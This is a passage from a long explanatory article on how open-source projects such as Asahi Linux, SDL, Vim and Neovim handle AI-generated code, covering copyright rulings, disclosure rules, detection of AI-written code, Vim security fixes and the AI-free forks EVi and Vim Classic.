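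Still, Asahi has more to lose than SDL. If an Apple lawyer found a confidential register name in a driver, Asahi could face questions about trade secrets as well as copyright, and the developers would have to show that they had learned the name legitimately. They also write much of their code for other projects to adopt, so they ask for a "clean paper trail" in Asahi Linux's *Copyright policy*. A driver of doubtful origin could therefore raise legal doubts about the Linux kernel too. The board says that open-source projects can't afford intellectual property lawsuits in US courts, and that the political situation there makes it very unlikely that they would win. Most volunteers couldn't afford such a lawsuit, but the board gives no evidence for its claim about the political situation.

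Asahi bans LLMs from any contribution, including documentation and engineering decisions. Contributors who break the rule get one warning, then a permanent ban. The project's reasons include copyright and the energy and water that LLMs use. The board also asserts that LLMs can't reason or take context into account, which is hard to reconcile with the security reports that impressed Stenberg and the kernel developers in the spring.

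### What judges have decided about copying

The main rulings on copying so far concern the companies that build LLMs. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of well-known German authors and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in answer to simple questions. The court found infringement in both the model and the chatbot's output.

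The more unusual finding was that the model itself contained a copy of the lyrics. A model stores numbers rather than lyrics, but the judges relied on the probabilities it gave to each successive piece of text, which were often close to 100% for the lyrics, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. They also refused to apply the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis, because they considered that a stored copy of the lyrics no longer serves any analysis.

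The ruling covers only nine songs, and the Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. Lyrics are also easier to protect by copyright than code, because much of code is dictated by its function. But if higher courts accept the reasoning, it would be hard to justify treating a memorised 60-line function differently. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes, in connection with GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, that GEMA wants licence fees from users who publish an AI's output as well as from AI companies. Copyright holders in code could likewise seek fees from users who publish AI-generated code.

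The EU's Court of Justice may soon address training. On 3 November 2026 an advocate general, who advises the court's judges, gave an opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but discussed them anyway. He treats training as involving reproduction of protected works, but finds that it doesn't conflict with their normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice their owners, which favours applying the text-mining exception to training. The judges don't have to follow the opinion, and even if they do, SDL would gain little, because somebody could still infringe by publishing a copy of a protected work that a lawfully trained model produced.

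In the most relevant US case, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They gave examples in which Copilot had allegedly reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" and without their licence terms. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering an author's name, copyright notice and similar information. On 16 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of that claim. Judge Miller (2026) reasoned in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that Copilot produces a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy.

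Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, argues that the programmers were trying to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. For a project like SDL, the ruling makes one kind of claim less likely in the western states that the court covers, but it doesn't make copied code safe to publish. By the time of the appeal, the programmers had only the claim under that provision and two for breach of contract left, so the judges weren't deciding whether a verbatim copy infringes copyright. The judges also held that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, which was enough to let them bring the case. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that the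 district court had already allowed the claims for breach of open-source licences to go ahead. Those claims weren't part of the appeal.

### Code that nobody owns

Suppose the contributor uses one prompt to get a function that turns a controller's identification number into a readable name, and submits the resulting 20 lines, which don't match any existing code. She wants to release them to SDL under the zlib licence, but in much of the world she probably doesn't own them.

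US law is clearest where no human took part. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that, he said, one of his programs had made on its own. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Copyright Office refused, an appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. That leaves the requirement of a human author in place, but the Court could still consider it later, according to *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Most programmers are not in Thaler's position, because they reject the first answer, ask again, and then change some of the second by hand.

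The Copyright Office addressed such mixtures in a January 2025 report, which the FSFE summarises. It concluded that prompts alone generally don't make someone an author, because a prompt expresses an idea and the system determines how that idea is carried out. The same prompt can produce different results, which suggests that the user doesn't control them. Revising the prompt 50 times doesn't help, because effort alone doesn't qualify a work for copyright. The Office compares repeated prompting to rolling the dice again.

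A person owns what she adds herself, and she may own the way she selects and arranges the generated parts. The US Copyright Office had already reached that result for Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text and the arrangement, but not in the individual pictures, which an image generator made. The FSFE applies the same reasoning to software. A programmer who designs a program and has an LLM fill in some of the functions can own the program as a whole without owning those functions. If she asks an LLM to correct code she wrote, she keeps her rights in whatever remains recognisably hers.

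European law is similar but less uniform. The Court of Justice requires a person's free and creative choices, and in 2023 a Prague court refused to recognise someone as the author of an image on the basis of a prompt. A Munich court rejected a claim to three AI-generated logos but left open the possibility that a long series of prompts might show enough of the user's personality. Older laws in Britain and Ireland treat the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author of a computer-generated work, though nobody has tested the British law on an LLM. The contributor might therefore own her 20 lines in London even if nobody owns them in California.

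Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, thinks people are too sure of the popular rule that AI output never has copyright, and notes that its best-known cases are all from the United States. Google has reported that AI generates 75% of its new code. If the rule were right, Guadamuz argues, much of one of the world's most profitable industries would be in the public domain. That would be awkward for software companies, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Guadamuz also suggests that existing law may already be able to protect much of this code, and the FSFE's account of mixed works supports that.

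### Does it matter under the zlib licence?

SDL would lose very little. If nobody owns the 20 lines, anyone may copy them, remove SDL's notice and claim to have written them, and SDL can't use copyright to object. The three zlib conditions still apply to the rest of SDL, which people wrote by hand. A studio that builds the library into a game would notice no difference, since the zlib licence already lets it do almost anything. SQLite's developers placed their code in the public domain, and companies still use it widely.

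The contributor can't truthfully tick SDL's box if a court would say that she isn't the author. This is a small problem, because a project that wanted such code could easily reword the declaration so that she licenses whatever rights she has. That wording would also work for the contributor in London, who may have some rights.

The risk is greater for a copyleft project. Open-source licences rely on copyright for their terms (FOSS Force, 2026). If a company breaks the GPL's terms, the copyright owner can sue, but nobody can sue over a function that has no copyright owner. One such function hardly matters, but if an LLM wrote most of a program from short prompts, a competitor could use those parts in a closed product, and the developers could enforce the GPL only over the rest.

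SDL's refusal of AI-generated code makes sense only because an LLM may reproduce someone else's code. If loss of copyright were the main danger, one would expect copyleft projects to refuse AI-generated code and permissive ones, like SDL, to accept it. A permissive licence makes the problem of copied code worse. If an LLM reproduces GPL code in a GPL project, the project still has to credit the author and check that the licence versions are compatible, but it already shares its source on roughly the terms the author asked for. SDL's licence doesn't require studios to share their source, as the GPL would.

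### Accepting the risk

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports open-source projects and enforces copyleft licences, addressed this difference in June 2026 in its 14-point *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*. It advises people who use LLMs to choose a copyleft licence where they can, as the safest approach while courts take years to decide. It says people who prefer other licences "have more to worry about" because every widely used LLM has trained on a lot of copyleft code. This partly supports Gordon, though the Conservancy doesn't call for a ban. SDL can't take the advice because a copyleft SDL would be much less useful to studios that sell closed-source games.

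The Conservancy also warns against jumping to conclusions about whether LLMs launder copyrighted code. It reminds contributors that an LLM usually starts from a codebase as well as a prompt, and that a patch to copyleft code has to carry that code's licence. The same reasoning suggests that a coding agent could more easily bring GPL code into SDL by adapting a file it has opened than by reproducing code it has memorised. For example, a contributor might tell her agent to see how a GPL music player handles resampling and to do the same in SDL. She can prevent this by not making such requests, and a project could reasonably forbid them whatever it thinks about LLMs in general.

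In 2003, SCO sued IBM over Unix code that it said had ended up in Linux, and the litigation lasted most of two decades. LWN reports that some kernel developers fear a repeat with LLM-generated code, but that the community was implicitly following guidance that allows such code from the Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports the kernel. Under that guidance, a contributor whose AI output includes other people's copyrighted material should confirm that she has their permission. A critic who posts as ell1e (2026) asked how contributors would know without spending hours researching every snippet. The guidance helps a contributor who recognises the copied code, but not the one with the 60 lines from the music player.

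Companies face both problems too, and they have far more AI-generated code. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that they are documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets. An open-source project can also document contributions, but it can't treat its code as a trade secret because the code is public.

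Records would help with copied code as well. The Conservancy asks contributors to state in each commit which LLM and version they used and how it helped, and to save their prompts. If a court later ruled that a model had memorised a GPL library, a project with such records could find the commits made with that model in minutes. SDL doesn't need these labels as long as everyone obeys its ban. But the FSFE says that it is next to impossible to tell whether an LLM wrote a given line, and worries that legal complications may push developers into hiding their use of AI. If a contributor ticked SDL's box falsely, the maintainers would have no list of commits to check. The tick wouldn't defeat an infringement claim, because liability is strict, though it might help to show that the maintainers hadn't copied anything on purpose.

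## Vim: AI-assisted code accepted if disclosed

Vim is a text editor that people control mostly from the keyboard, using single-letter commands to move around and change text. Bram Moolenaar created it and maintained it for more than 30 years. He had named two co-maintainers by the time he died in August 2023, but most changes still went through him. LWN's *The state of Vim* describes what followed, based on a talk Christian Brabandt gave in November 2024. Brabandt, who had contributed since about 2006, took over as main maintainer. Several others joined him, all unpaid. He merges most changes himself, because each one raises Vim's version number and two people merging at once can cause conflicts. He called this a full-time job, which he does alongside another full-time job.

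Neovim is an older fork of Vim. Its developers wanted code that was easier to maintain and extend, but they still copy many of Vim's fixes. In their contributor guide, they suggest this work to people who know Vim well but don't know where to start. AI-generated code that Vim accepts can therefore end up in Neovim.

### An accusation and a rule

In November 2025 Brian Carbone posted a comment claiming that a contributor to both projects had probably been using an LLM, and listed the contributions he meant. Brabandt thought this was unfair. Someone has since hidden the comment as off-topic, and the contributor never confirmed or denied the claim, according to LWN. Vim had no rule about AI at the time, so using an LLM wouldn't have broken one.

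The discussion moved on to whether Vim should accept such code at all, and the project decided to accept it. On 31 December Brabandt (2025), in *Update Contributing.md on the use of AI*, added six sentences to Vim's contributor guide. The first is "When using AI for contributions, please disclose this." The others require AI-generated code to follow Vim's style and pass an automatic style check, and include instructions to test changes and keep unrelated fixes separate. Apart from disclosure, a maintainer would want the same from a person working without AI. The guide had the same text in March 2026.

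The request for disclosure covers AI-assisted code, so someone who only used an LLM to find a bug should mention it. Brabandt didn't say where to disclose this or in how much detail, and he set no penalty for failing to do so.

He didn't address copyright in the new sentences either. Vim's general terms already treat anyone who submits a change as agreeing to release it under Vim's licence. The guide recommends but doesn't require a sign-off, the declaration on which QEMU based its ban. If a contributor leaves it out, Brabandt usually adds one in their name, so a sign-off in Vim's history doesn't prove that the contributor considered where the code came from.

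*No guidance for AI coding agents* (Brabandt, 2026) added an AGENTS.md file to Vim in April. The file has 325 lines and is meant to help coding agents write acceptable patches, whereas SDL had used its 11-line file to turn them away. Vim's file explains how to run the tests, where to put braces, and which of Vim's own functions to use instead of the standard ones. It also tells agents to reproduce a bug before claiming it exists, and to read the code instead of relying on their training. It requires agents to include a sign-off, which the guide for people only recommends.

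LWN calls Neovim's rule similar to Vim's, but as of May 2026 Neovim's didn't ask for disclosure. Contributors of AI-assisted work must review it before asking anyone else to, and must remove repeated code and what the guide calls "verbosity and blathering" from comments and descriptions. *Vim Classic is a Vim Fork*, from It's FOSS, reports that the project labels some pull requests "AI assisted". Because contributors don't have to disclose AI use, the label can only cover cases where they mentioned it or somebody noticed.

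Vim also uses AI to review code, which makes its disclosure rule harder to apply. In March, *Vim PR review using CodeRabbit* (Hakkadaikon, 2026) suggested adding an AI reviewer, and Brabandt asked whether it was better than the Copilot integration Vim already had. He found CodeRabbit a bit verbose and worried that it requested permission to change Vim's code. If a contributor writes a patch by hand and then corrects a mistake that Copilot points out, she has used AI for her contribution, but only because the project ran it on her patch, and it would be odd to expect her to disclose that to the people who set it up.

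### How much AI-assisted code has Vim accepted?

By mid-April 2026, LWN had counted at least seven openly AI-assisted commits in Vim and 22 in Neovim. One of them, which LWN considered trivial, corrected a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). Another dealt with a security problem in how Vim handles composing characters, which are marks, such as accents or Hebrew vowel points, that Unicode can store separately from their letters.

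The second fix is almost certainly the one in Brabandt (2026), *crash with composing char in collection range*. In a Vim search, the pattern [a-f] matches any letter from a to f. If the last character of such a range carried a composing mark, Vim used the character to end the range and then processed it again because of the mark. This corrupted the list of steps Vim uses to build the search and could crash Vim. With the fix, Vim skips the mark if it has already used the character to end a range. Brabandt also made a later step tolerate damaged patterns and added a test that reproduces the crash. He marked the commit "supported by AI" but did not record which LLM he had used or what it had contributed.

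Neovim's developers copied Brabandt's fix, along with the words "supported by AI". Some of Neovim's 22 commits may therefore have come from Vim, so adding the two counts could count those commits twice.

The number of Vim commits crediting an AI rose quickly after LWN's count. Six of 37 consecutive commits from 29 April to 5 May did so, almost as many in a week as LWN had found in total. Some of the increase may be due to better labelling, since AGENTS.md, added on 26 April, explained how to credit AI help. LWN's count was also a minimum.

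Two of the six are by Jesse Rosenstock, who credited Google's Gemini for help with an unreliable test and a scrolling bug. Hirohito Higashi used Claude for a fix to mouse clicks on the status line. Brabandt wrote the other three, which stop Vim from mishandling text that an attacker might supply. For example, Vim had been passing a database file's name through the system shell, so a malicious name could run a command.

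All six were among the 27 numbered patches in that stretch, and the other ten commits were mostly documentation, translations and syntax files. Vim had reached patch 9.2.1421 by late November, according to Debian's *vim*, the Linux distribution's tracking page for the editor. If AI helped with the same share of the 974 patches after that week, the total would be slightly more than 200. That estimate is based on a single week, so the true figure could be very different. For Neovim, It's FOSS reports only that there were by then a fair number of labelled pull requests and that the project had merged many of them.

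An accurate count of AI-assisted commits requires searching for several phrases, because the disclosures vary. AGENTS.md says to acknowledge AI with a "Co-Authored-By" line. A week after adding that instruction, Brabandt used such a line to credit Claude Opus 4.7 in one commit, but on the same day he wrote only "Supported by AI" in two others. The Software Freedom Conservancy advised in June that disclosures name the LLM and its version, which those two do not.

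### Can anyone tell who wrote the code?

Carbone's accusation went unresolved because nothing in a finished patch proves whether a person or an LLM wrote it. LowEndBox's *Vim Fracturing Along LLM Lines*, a blog post scornful of the forks, makes this point well. If a programmer has an LLM write a function, reviews it and puts it in her code, the project has to rely on her honesty about where it came from.

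Reviewers may recognise AI-generated code by long comments that explain the obvious, the same check repeated three times, or habits from another project. But careful contributors remove these signs, as Vim and Neovim both require. An agent that follows Vim's AGENTS.md will also write code that looks like Vim's from the start. These requirements are sensible, because reviewers shouldn't have to read padding. They also mean that the AI-generated code that is easiest to recognise is usually code that a reviewer would reject anyway.

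People can write like that too. A newcomer might comment every line because a teacher told her to, and someone who writes in a second language might run only the description through an LLM. A reviewer who judges by style could suspect both and miss an experienced programmer who has tidied up an LLM's work.

A program that detects AI-generated code could be more consistent, but it would still make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how common such code is. Suppose a detector recognises 80% of AI-generated patches and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. These figures are invented only to show the arithmetic, and may well be too optimistic for short fixes, since three lines of code contain very little for a detector to analyse.

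| Out of 200 patches | Project that accepts AI | Project with a well-observed ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 33 | 4 |
| AI-generated and flagged | 26 | 3 |
| Human-written but flagged | 8 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about a quarter | about three quarters |

The first project has about the same share of AI credits as Vim had in that week of spring 2026. A maintainer there could reasonably respond to a flag by asking the contributor whether she forgot to disclose AI use. In the second project, most people obey the ban, so most of the patches that the detector flags comply with it. Closing every flagged request would turn away about three honest contributors for each person who broke the rule, and that ratio would rise if more people obeyed the ban.

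Asking the contributor to explain the patch is more useful. If she can't explain why the change is correct, the maintainer has a good reason to reject it, whoever wrote it. This works well against code the contributor doesn't understand, but it helps much less against copied code, which she may understand.

Disclosure rules depend on honesty as much as bans do, and Linux kernel contributors often don't follow theirs. In LWN's report on version 7.0, released in April 2026, Jonathan Corbet found the kernel's tag for AI assistance on only 31 of 14,251 commits. He wrote that it had been clear for a while that many contributors omit the tag when they should add it. A project's count of labels therefore misses an unknown number of people who used AI without disclosing it.

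A contributor who admits to using an LLM can still get her patch merged at Vim, though, while at SDL she would have to throw away whatever the LLM wrote. This should make disclosure more common in projects that accept AI. But Carbone's comment suggests that a contributor who has seen a colleague publicly accused may say nothing. Brabandt's own labels probably help, because they show newcomers that the maintainer admits to using AI himself.

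### Did AI-assisted changes bring security flaws into Vim?

Vim fixed dozens of security flaws in 2026, and some users blame AI-assisted changes. Debian's page lists 37 flaws with CVE numbers from that year for Debian 12, one of its older releases. None of the summaries connects a flaw with an AI-assisted change, but this is weak evidence against that claim because they usually list the version that fixed a flaw and omit the one that introduced it.

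To trace a flaw, someone would have to find the commit that first added the lines that the fix changed, then check its date and whether it credits an AI. No LLM wrote lines from 2015, but if the lines are from 2025 and carry no label, it remains unclear whether an LLM wrote them, for the same reasons that Carbone's question remained unanswered.

Debian's summaries give a starting point for only one of the 37, CVE-2026-134832, which began with patch 9.2.0405 in spring 2026. The patch restricted remote addresses in tag files, which tell Vim where a project defines each of its functions. MiguelBarro (2026), in *Create a fallback compatibility option for patch 9.2.0405*, complained that it had stopped people from using tag files to open code on other computers. An attacker could get around the restriction by writing a web address in an escaped form. Someone who downloaded a malicious project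 and jumped to one of its functions might then send the attacker private settings from her machine. But remote addresses had worked without that restriction before the patch, so even if an LLM helped to write it, the patch added incomplete protection and left users no worse off than before.

Several other flaws followed incomplete fixes. In February Vim (2026) warned that a malicious web address could run commands through netrw, the plugin that lets Vim browse files and open them over a network, because the plugin checked the remote computer's name too loosely. A later patch fixed another command injection in netrw through different kinds of address. In August Vim (2026) described a similar case in its built-in terminal, where an earlier patch had rejected sizes that were missing, zero or negative but not those that were too large.

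An LLM or a tired volunteer could easily produce such a narrow fix, which deals only with the reported example. On 29 April Brabandt changed Vimball, a tool for installing plugins, because an attacker could insert commands into its installation record through strange file names. Months later he or a colleague had to fix another flaw, which let an archive replace the whole record. Brabandt's April commit doesn't credit an AI, and nothing else suggests he used one.

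An AI-assisted security fix did break a feature in early May, though it didn't introduce a security flaw. Vim's "path" option lists the folders where it looks for files. An attacker could set this option from inside a text file and include a shell command, which Vim ran when the user opened the file and asked for file name suggestions. With AI support, Brabandt made Vim ignore such commands. In the same patch, he also stopped text files from setting "path" at all, for consistency with a related option. Some people rely on that feature, and he restored it two days later, after another maintainer pointed out the problem, but still had Vim ignore the commands. The log doesn't show whether the extra restriction came from him or the LLM.

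Much of the remaining evidence points to old code. Six of the 37 flaws are in Vim's spell checking, where a specially made dictionary file or an overlong word could make Vim write outside the memory it had set aside. In his 2024 talk, Brabandt described spell checking as largely unchanged since Vim 7, the version that was current when he started contributing. A recent edit may have introduced one of the six, but most are probably much older than LLMs that write code. The flaw with composing characters, which an AI helped to fix, arrived with the eleventh patch after version 9.1, and that version came out on 2 January 2024, nearly two years before Vim had a rule on AI.

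A more likely reason for the long list is that more people were looking. By the spring, LLMs had become much better at finding flaws, as curl's and the kernel's developers had noticed, and a large program more than 30 years old has plenty to find. The summaries don't record how each flaw was discovered, so this is an inference from what happened in other projects.

One of the netrw flaws can be dated with more confidence. A folder with a specially chosen name could plant commands in the plugin's history file, and Vim would run them the next time it read the file. AlmaLinux's *Backport upstream patch 9.2.0495* records how the fix reached Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, which still ships Vim 8.2, first released in 2019. That version already contained the faulty line, so the recent AI-assisted changes to Vim can't have caused the flaw. Ymir, an AI agent that Red Hat uses to maintain its software,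 wrote the backport, so a user who had stayed on Vim 8.2 to avoid AI-generated code would have received some with the security update.

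## EVi and Vim Classic: two forks without AI-generated code

A user can't avoid AI-generated code just by staying on an old version of Vim, because the security updates may contain some, as Red Hat's did. Somebody has to maintain the old version without adding any. In March 2026 two programmers set out to do that. A programmer who goes by NerdNextDoor started EVi on the code-hosting site Codeberg, and Drew DeVault started Vim Classic on SourceHut, a hosting site he founded.

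Each fork began as a copy of a Vim version that its creator believed to predate AI-generated code, and both projects have since aimed to add only changes that people wrote. This approach loses every human-written improvement made to Vim after the copied version. Removing the AI-assisted commits from the newest Vim would have kept far more of the recent work, since LWN had found only a handful of openly AI-assisted commits by mid-April. But developers can only remove commits they can identify, and Carbone's accusation had put an unknown number of unlabelled commits under suspicion. Removing a commit can also break later changes that depend on it.

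### Choosing a starting version

An older version of Vim is more certain to be free of LLM-written code and has less code to maintain, but it also has fewer features and can't run some newer plugins.

NerdNextDoor chose Vim 9.1.0, from January 2024, which has most of the features users now expect. According to LWN, the people around EVi thought it unlikely that anyone had used an LLM on Vim before then. They were probably right, but a contributor could have accepted a few lines from GitHub Copilot, which had been on sale since June 2022, or from ChatGPT, which had been available for 13 months when 9.1.0 came out.

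EVi is based on Vim 9.1.0, according to LWN's April article and EVi's website. Some early reports instead gave a version from January 2026, which would have been an odd choice because Vim already had its rule accepting AI-assisted code by then. If NerdNextDoor did begin with that version, the project dropped it within weeks.

DeVault went back much further, to Vim 8.2.0148, from January 2020. Copilot didn't exist then, so this version is very unlikely to contain AI-generated code. But he went back that far because of Vim9 script, not AI. In *A eulogy for Vim* (DeVault, 2026), he explains that he considered 9.0, the last version released in Moolenaar's lifetime, and decided against it for that reason.

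Vim has its own scripting language for plugins and settings. Vim9 script, a newer and faster form of that language, was the main attraction of version 9.0. It was still young when Moolenaar died, and the current maintainers have done a great deal of work on it since. DeVault said he didn't have the time or energy to go through that work and decide what to keep. Vim Classic therefore starts from patch 8.2.0148, the last one before Vim9 script arrived, and runs older plugins but not those written in the new language. A commenter quoted in Slashdot's *Vim Classic 8.3 Launched as an AI-Free Vim Fork* mocked DeVault for going six and a half years into the past "just to avoid 'AI'". By EVi's reasoning, about four of those years weren't needed to avoid AI, and DeVault gave them up to save himself the work of reviewing Vim9 script.

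An episode at Debian suggests that he was right to worry. In March 2025 Sean Whitton tried to backport a Vim security fix to the version in Debian 11. It crashed in testing, and he wrote in Debian's email thread *Re* (2025) that the job was too difficult "without becoming a vimscript compilation expert". He proposed leaving the flaw unfixed, given its severity. A few days later another developer, Adrian Bunk, got the fix working by first adding an earlier fix that it depended on, and Whitton (2025) thanked him and promised to study it. Vim compiles functions only if they are in Vim9 script, so Vim Classic doesn't have the compilation code that Whitton struggled with. EVi's developers now have to maintain that code.

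Both forks also lack some bugs that were introduced with later features. The crash with composing characters, which Brabandt fixed with AI support, entered Vim eleven patches after 9.1.0. Neither fork needs that fix unless it has copied the patch that caused the crash.

Other cases are less clear. At the end of March 2026, Vim's developers warned of a serious flaw that let a text file run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it. The attack can use a modeline, a line in the file that changes Vim's settings when the file opens. A feature added in patch 9.1.1178 had made one of the settings involved dangerous, and neither fork started with that feature. But the warning also covered two other settings and a function, so the forks' developers still had to find out how much of it applied to their older code.

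### DeVault's case against AI

DeVault wrote his essay as a mourner. He described Vim as almost an extra limb and has its movement keys, hjkl, tattooed on his wrist. He declined to guess what Moolenaar would have thought of generative AI, and said it wasn't his place to call the current maintainers disrespectful.

He objected to the harm he thinks the AI industry does. He blamed it for rising energy prices in poor communities, damage to wildlife and fresh water, pollution, dangerous cobalt mines in Africa, lost jobs and fascist propaganda. He also expected a financial bubble that would ruin millions of poor people when it burst. He didn't want to use software with "slop" in it, and he forked Vim to keep his conscience clear. He didn't point to a bad commit or argue that AI had made Vim less reliable.

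The essay's one statistic is wrong. DeVault wrote that the AI boom was driving data centres to consume "a full 1.5% of the world's total energy production". The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so data centres used about 0.3% of the total. That figure includes data centres that store email and stream films, so AI's share was smaller. Data centres have used more energy each year since, but they can't have used five times as much by March 2026.

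DeVault's argument doesn't depend much on that number. If a new data centre raises electricity bills in a poor town, the people who live there have to pay them, however small its share of world consumption. It is harder for him to explain how forking a text editor helps, since the energy Claude used to help with a few Vim patches is negligible and a fork won't close a data centre. He came close to answering this in an interview with the photographer and former programmer Polak, *Drew DeVault on an AI-free version of Vim*. He said that his work moves things forward a little and might add up if many people do the same, though he admitted that this wasn't much of a relief.

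He also gave Polak practical reasons, including that maintainers need to know where their code came from, which he considers "utterly impossible" when LLMs are involved. Copied code is a real risk, but he overstates it. A contributor can record which model she used and her prompts, so maintainers can at least find her commits again.

He also said research has established that LLMs make their users less competent. He cited no study, and "established" is a strong word, but the worry makes sense for a fork in particular, because a fork doesn't inherit upstream's experts and has to train its own. EVi's developers, none of whom had contributed to Vim before, say they are learning its code by fixing bugs and adding features. Someone who had an LLM write those changes would learn less.

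DeVault's argument about craft is harder to assess. He believes that the hardest part of programming "has never been writing code, but knowing what code to write", and that LLMs encourage people to skip the thinking. But by that standard, if Brabandt works out what is wrong and how to fix it, then lets Claude type the fix, he has done the hard part himself. DeVault would presumably reply that few people limit LLMs to typing, and a commit message can't show who did the thinking.

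The rest of the interview is political. DeVault argues that generative AI works against anyone who lives on a salary, including programmers, and that armies use it to choose whom to kill. He repeats an allegation that Claude was involved in the bombing of a school in Iran that killed 120 children, without giving evidence. He also says authoritarians "like Peter Thiel and his colleagues" lead companies like Palantir and Anthropic. Thiel co-founded and chairs Palantir, but he doesn't run Anthropic.

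He has compared people who use or defend AI to "good Germans". He says one reader told him the comparison had persuaded them to give up AI.

### EVi's reasons and the replies

EVi's developers have argued much less. They said they aimed to build on Vim "while avoiding AI taint", and on their website they describe EVi as a fork from before Vim used AI. Under the rule quoted by LowEndBox, they permanently ban anyone who tries to submit an AI-written patch, "with no chance of appealing", whereas even Asahi Linux gives one warning first.

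The rule is not entirely clear about AI-assisted code. The first part prohibits using generative AI "for patches", which could include using it to find the bug, but the second part limits the penalty, a permanent ban, to AI-written patches and AI-created pull requests. A contributor who asked an LLM why Vim crashed and then wrote the fix herself might be breaking the first part but not the second, so she would be wise to ask before submitting it.

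Programmers on the forum Hacker News were mostly unimpressed when todsacerdoti posted a link to the project under the title *EVi, a Hard-Fork of Vim*. Several wanted to know which parts of Vim were tainted. One found a commit that named Claude as a co-author, and another found several marked as supported by AI. A third explained that some people object to any LLM contribution on principle, so they don't care which lines are affected.

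Anyone can already compile an old version of Vim, as one commenter pointed out, and that may be enough for someone who edits only her own files. But an old version keeps its known security flaws, so a fork is worth having only if somebody fixes them. Another sceptic doubted that anybody would. "A fork is a lot of work," he wrote, and he asked to hear how this one was doing in a year, or even in three months.

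Somebody else concluded that Vim's contributors should use whatever tools they like and leave AI out of the commit message. If many people follow that advice, the forks will struggle to avoid Vim's AI-assisted patches, which they can do now only because Brabandt and his colleagues label them. Without labels, a fork's developers would have to trust every recent patch or none of them.

LowEndBox objected that few people write code for editors like Vim, that only a small fraction of them strongly oppose AI, and that two forks now divide that fraction. LWN was a little more hopeful, because both forks need human-written security fixes and some people might help with both. But the forks started from Vim versions four years apart, so a fix for one may need reworking for the other.

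### When upstream uses AI to fix a security flaw

On 6 May 2026, *patch 9.2.0450* (Brabandt, 2026) fixed a flaw in Vim's spell checking, with Claude Opus 4.7 credited as co-author. Most of the spell-checking code is much older than either fork's starting version, so both forks very probably inherited the flaw. It's unclear whether either has fixed it.

The flaw comes from a multiplication. Vim checks spelling against a dictionary file, and one section of that file contains rules for compound words. The file gives the section's length, which Vim uses to calculate how much memory to set aside. With UTF-8, the usual text encoding, it needs four times the length, plus 7 bytes. But Vim stored the result as a 32-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647.

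Suppose an attacker makes a dictionary in which this length is 1,073,741,829. Four times that, plus 7, is 4,294,967,323. The computer keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which subtracts 4,294,967,296 and leaves 27. Vim then sets aside 27 bytes and starts a loop that would write about a billion. Brabandt's public warning, *Heap Buffer Overflow in spell file loading affects Vim &lt; 9.2.0450* (2026), puts the practical overrun at about 75 bytes, enough to crash the editor.

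With Claude's help, he changed the calculation to use a type that holds larger numbers, and made Vim reject any such section longer than 100,000 bytes. He also added a test. A fork's developers can copy this patch, write their own, or leave the flaw unfixed.

Copying the patch would take a few minutes if the surrounding code hasn't changed much. Vim's licence allows it, and Vim's developers have already tested the result. But the fork would then contain code that an LLM helped to write, though perhaps not much. Daniel Cervera of Microsoft, who reported the flaw, had also suggested a fix. The credit to Claude doesn't show which lines came from whom, so the fork's maintainers would have to reject the whole patch to keep their promise.

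Copying patches quickly can also bring in mistakes. If a fork had immediately copied the fix to Vim's "path" setting in *patch 9.2.0435* (Brabandt, 2026), its users would have lost the feature that Brabandt restored two days later.

**Writing a new fix** is practical here because Brabandt's warning includes the function's name, the faulty lines and a length that triggers the overflow. A programmer who had read only the warning could work out that the calculation is safe for any length up to (2,147,483,647 − 7) ÷ 4, or 536,870,910, and add a line that rejects anything longer. That would stop the overflow without looking much like Claude's version. She might also choose a much lower limit, since no legitimate dictionary needs half a billion bytes of compound rules.

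She would need to avoid looking at Brabandt's patch first, which takes some discipline because the warning links to it. A larger project could have one person read the patch and describe the problem to another, who writes the fix. EVi has four people, so this would take up half the team.

For very small fixes, even that may not produce different code. In June, *patch 9.2.0662* (Matsumoto, 2026) fixed another spell-checking flaw that let a malicious dictionary make Vim write past the end of a list. With AI support, Matsumoto added a check that makes Vim stop before the list is full, as similar functions nearby already did. Any competent programmer would copy the same check from the neighbouring code. The fork would then contain nearly the same line as Vim, and nobody could prove that its author hadn't copied it from Matsumoto.

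Whether that matters depends on the reason for refusing AI. If the worry is copyright, probably nobody owns a check that can sensibly be written only one way. A user who wants an editor made by people may be satisfied that a person understood the problem and solved it, even if an LLM had reached the same answer first. A user who wants no benefit from AI at all has a harder time, because she can't always tell whether an LLM found the flaw. DeVault promises that people maintain Vim Classic without AI tools, and writing a fix from a description keeps that promise.

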